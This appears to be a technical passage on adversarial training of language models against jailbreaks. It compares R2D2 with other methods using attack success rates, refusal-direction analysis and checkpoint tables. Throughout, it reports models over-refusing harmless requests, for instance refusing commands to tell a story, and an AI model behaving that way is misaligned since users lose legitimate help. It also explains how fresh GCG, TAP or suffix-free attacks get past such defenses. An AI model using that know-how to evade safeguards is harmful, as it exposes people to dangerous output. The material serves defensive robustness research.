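$$L=-\log\bigl(1-P(t\mid x)\bigr)-\log P(r\mid x)+L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

GCG raises $P(t\mid x)$ by changing $x$, and the first term lowers it by changing the model.

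Over 500 training steps, this adds up to 20,000 GCG steps, or about 110 for each place in the pool, compared with the usual 500 for a single request. The model therefore trains against attacks that are updated as it changes but are never optimized very thoroughly.

Training on a fixed set takes much less compute, but the attacks can't adapt as the model learns. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Their fixed set contained harmful requests with no attack added. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 400 harmful requests, and how often each model answered safe but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts.

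| Model | Extra training | GCG | PAIR | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | Fixed requests | 28.3% | 29.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 92.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed requests | 57.5% | 43.4% | 88.4% |
| Mistral 7B | R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 80.0% |

The running search helped most on Mistral against GCG, the attack used in training. Against PAIR, training on fixed requests had already produced most of Mistral's improvement. R2D2 also increased refusals of safe prompts on both models.

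An adaptive attacker can still produce training examples with little variety. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) added examples from an adaptive attacker to a fixed set of prompt injections. Training on the combined set reduced the success rate of the kinds of attack it contained but not of other strategies, because the new examples had converged on two templates.

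### A model that resists suffixes better than plain requests

Mazeika and colleagues compared their R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model but without R2D2 training. The table shows the share of 400 requests that received a harmful answer.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
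| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

GCG's success rate fell by 64 points, but the running search may have contributed less to that drop than the comparison suggests. Zephyr answered about two-thirds of the harmful requests with no attack, so much of the drop could come from learning to refuse plain requests, which training on a fixed set of requests might also have taught it.

The R2D2 model also resisted GCG better than it resisted plain requests. The difference is clearest on 100 requests that came with background material, where the model gave harmful answers to 48% as written and 21% with a GCG attack. It had apparently learned to treat text that looks like an optimized suffix as a reason to refuse. An attacker could do better by leaving the suffix out, so 5.5% is not a good estimate of how often the safeguard fails.

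Mazeika and colleagues judged that R2D2 largely preserved the model's general performance, because it scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and a comparable model scored 6.5. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a serious problem that this test missed. The released model answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like most of the harmful requests in its training. It had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands, so it refused to tell a story when told to but agreed when asked politely.

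### Attack success and refusal at each checkpoint

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed these changes through training in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They trained two copies of Mistral 7B for 500 steps, one with R2D2 and one on ordinary conversations alone. For the main comparison, they generated one set of GCG attacks and replayed it against every saved checkpoint. They also ran new GCG and AutoDAN searches against three of the R2D2 checkpoints.

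The starting checkpoint in the table is the first at which each model refused consistently (step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for ordinary training). Attack figures are shares of harmful requests. Refusal figures are shares of XSTest's safe prompts and count partial refusals as refusals.

| Checkpoint | R2D2, replayed GCG | R2D2, new GCG | R2D2, new AutoDAN | R2D2, safe prompts refused | Ordinary, replayed GCG | Ordinary, safe prompts refused |
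|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | – | – | 100% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
| Step 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| Step 100 | 0% | – | – | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| Step 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| Step 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

Three people also rated replies to 60 harmless requests. At step 50, the R2D2 model gave no useful answers. By step 500, it was at least partly helpful on 52 requests and clearly helpful on 15. The ordinary model was at least partly helpful on all 60 and clearly helpful on 13.

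### Three reasons attack success can fall

A lower attack success rate can mean that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better, that it refuses more of everything, or that the old attacks no longer suit the model. Replayed attacks fail in all three cases, so a tester also needs new attacks and harmless requests:

| What changed | Replayed attacks | New attacks | Harmless requests |
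|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes harm better | Fail | Fail | Answered |
| The model refuses more of everything | Fail | Fail | Refused |
| The old attacks no longer fit | Fail | Succeed | Answered |

At step 50, Lan and colleagues' model still refused every request, including harmless ones, so its perfect score against new attacks is little evidence of robustness.

At step 250, the model still refused two-thirds of the safe prompts, but new GCG attacks succeeded on 41.5% of harmful requests, about twelve times the rate for replayed attacks. The replayed attacks rarely succeeded, both because the model refused so many prompts in general and because the attacks were outdated.

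By step 500, most of the general refusal had gone. Replayed attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 57.8% against the ordinarily trained model, but new GCG attacks on the R2D2 model succeeded 61.3% of the time. Lan and colleagues didn't run new attacks against the ordinary model, so we don't know whether R2D2 still had any advantage against an attacker who adapts.

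There is some evidence that the R2D2 model also recognized harm better. On StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful information a model gives in response to harmful requests, it scored 0.264 at step 500, compared with 0.465 for the ordinary model. Some of that gap probably exists because the R2D2 model refuses more in general, since it still refused three times as many safe prompts.

In this experiment, the new search that succeeded used the same method as the training, whereas a different kind of search succeeded against Mazeika and colleagues' model. On their 200 simplest requests, GCG succeeded on none and TAP on 76.5%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that grade or rank text. Training them against token swaps did not reliably protect them from inserted passages.

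General refusal can also make newer models look more robust than they are. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* attributes much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP to refusals to engage. Comparing only the prompts that both models answer helps check for this effect. With a persuasion attack, a gap remained among answered prompts, which the study interprets as a real decline in robustness.

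### How far the refusal directions moved

Lan and colleagues compared R2D2 with ordinary training and found that the model whose refusal directions moved further was less robust to replayed attacks. Refusal directions are patterns of activation that affect whether a model refuses. They measured movement as the angle between the leading directions at the starting checkpoint and at step 500. The largest angle was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for ordinary training, and replayed attacks succeeded more than twice as often on the ordinarily trained model.

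That is enough to reject the idea that more movement always brings more robustness, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training moved the directions further than R2D2 did. The measurements began at step 30 for R2D2, after it had learned to refuse everything, and at step 5 for ordinary training. They also compare three leading directions, although the first accounts for at least 95% of the measured differences between harmful and safe prompts, so the largest angle may describe directions that hardly matter.

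Changing a model's refusal directions can still be harmful when the model already has good safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) limited how much later training could change these directions in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and attacks succeeded less often than after unrestricted training. Lan and colleagues, by contrast, started from a base model, which had no safety training to preserve.

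They also looked for the single direction that best controlled refusal with little effect on safe prompts. With R2D2, this direction stayed around layer 24 through step 100 and had moved to layer 0 by step 250, when attacks were starting to work again. With ordinary training, it was already in an early layer at step 50.

### No sign of a backup mechanism

R2D2's early robustness could also have come from a larger refusal mechanism with several independent parts, so that an attack that disabled one would leave the others working. Lan and colleagues looked for this with a measure called effective rank. If $q_i$ is the share of the difference between harmful and safe prompts that lies along the $i$-th independent direction, the effective rank is

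$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Bigr).$$

The measure equals 1 when everything lies along one direction and 2 when two directions matter equally. It stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 throughout both kinds of training, so there was no sign that the mechanism had grown.

This doesn't rule out a backup. Every measurement was averaged over the same harmful and safe prompts, so it could have missed a mechanism specific to one kind of harm. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would remove one direction and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

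Yu and colleagues ran part of this test. With the refusal direction removed, their R2D2 models gave harmful answers to 43.9% of requests on Llama-3 and 44.6% on Mistral, compared with 50.8% and 70.0% for models trained on fixed requests. R2D2 thus made Mistral considerably less dependent on that direction, though it still depended heavily on it.

Yu and colleagues' own method does better by removing the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. After this training, the rate of harmful answers with the direction removed fell to 10.4% on Llama-3 and 21.1% on Mistral. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly trains new refusal mechanisms while disabling earlier ones.

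R2D2 also teaches the same refusal every time, which may be partly why it doesn't produce a backup. The varied openings in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* did produce one, at least in a model with 1 billion parameters.

### When removing a direction increases refusal

Lan and colleagues then removed the best direction, or three directions from the same layer, while the model ran. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, removing a refusal direction made models refuse less. In the later R2D2 checkpoints, it made the model refuse more. These are the results at step 500:

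| Directions removed | Replayed GCG success | Safe prompts refused | Harmless requests answered at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
| One | 0.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Three | 0% | 96.8% | 38.3% |

Removing three directions brought back general refusal. Removing one stopped nearly all the attacks with a moderate loss of helpfulness, but only new attacks against the altered model could show whether it was more secure. The attacks tested were old ones, and changing the model's activations may simply have disrupted suffixes that depended on them.

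The same experiment at step 50 shows that counting refusals also isn't enough to tell whether the model has recovered. Removing three directions lowered refusal of safe prompts from 100% to zero, but every reply to a separate set of 60 harmless requests was empty or nonsensical.

### What one 7B model can support

Lan and colleagues' results show that a zero attack success rate can come from a useless model, and that replayed attacks can greatly understate a model's weakness. The study used one base model, one random seed and two training methods, which is enough to show that both can happen but not how often.

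R2D2 may produce different results when different teams use it. Mazeika and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B for 500 steps with the same pool settings, and new GCG attacks succeeded on 5.5% of requests instead of 61.3%. Lan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited what the model could learn. The more robust model also refused 23 of 40 harmless commands, so the two versions may balance security and usefulness differently.

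The study also can't isolate the effect of the running search. Its ordinary training included no harmful requests from R2D2's pool, so the two models differ both in whether they practiced refusing attacks and in whether those attacks kept changing. Training a third model to refuse a fixed set of GCG attacks would separate these effects. The comparison would need several training runs. It would also need new attacks at every checkpoint, because a running search should matter most against an attacker who is still searching.
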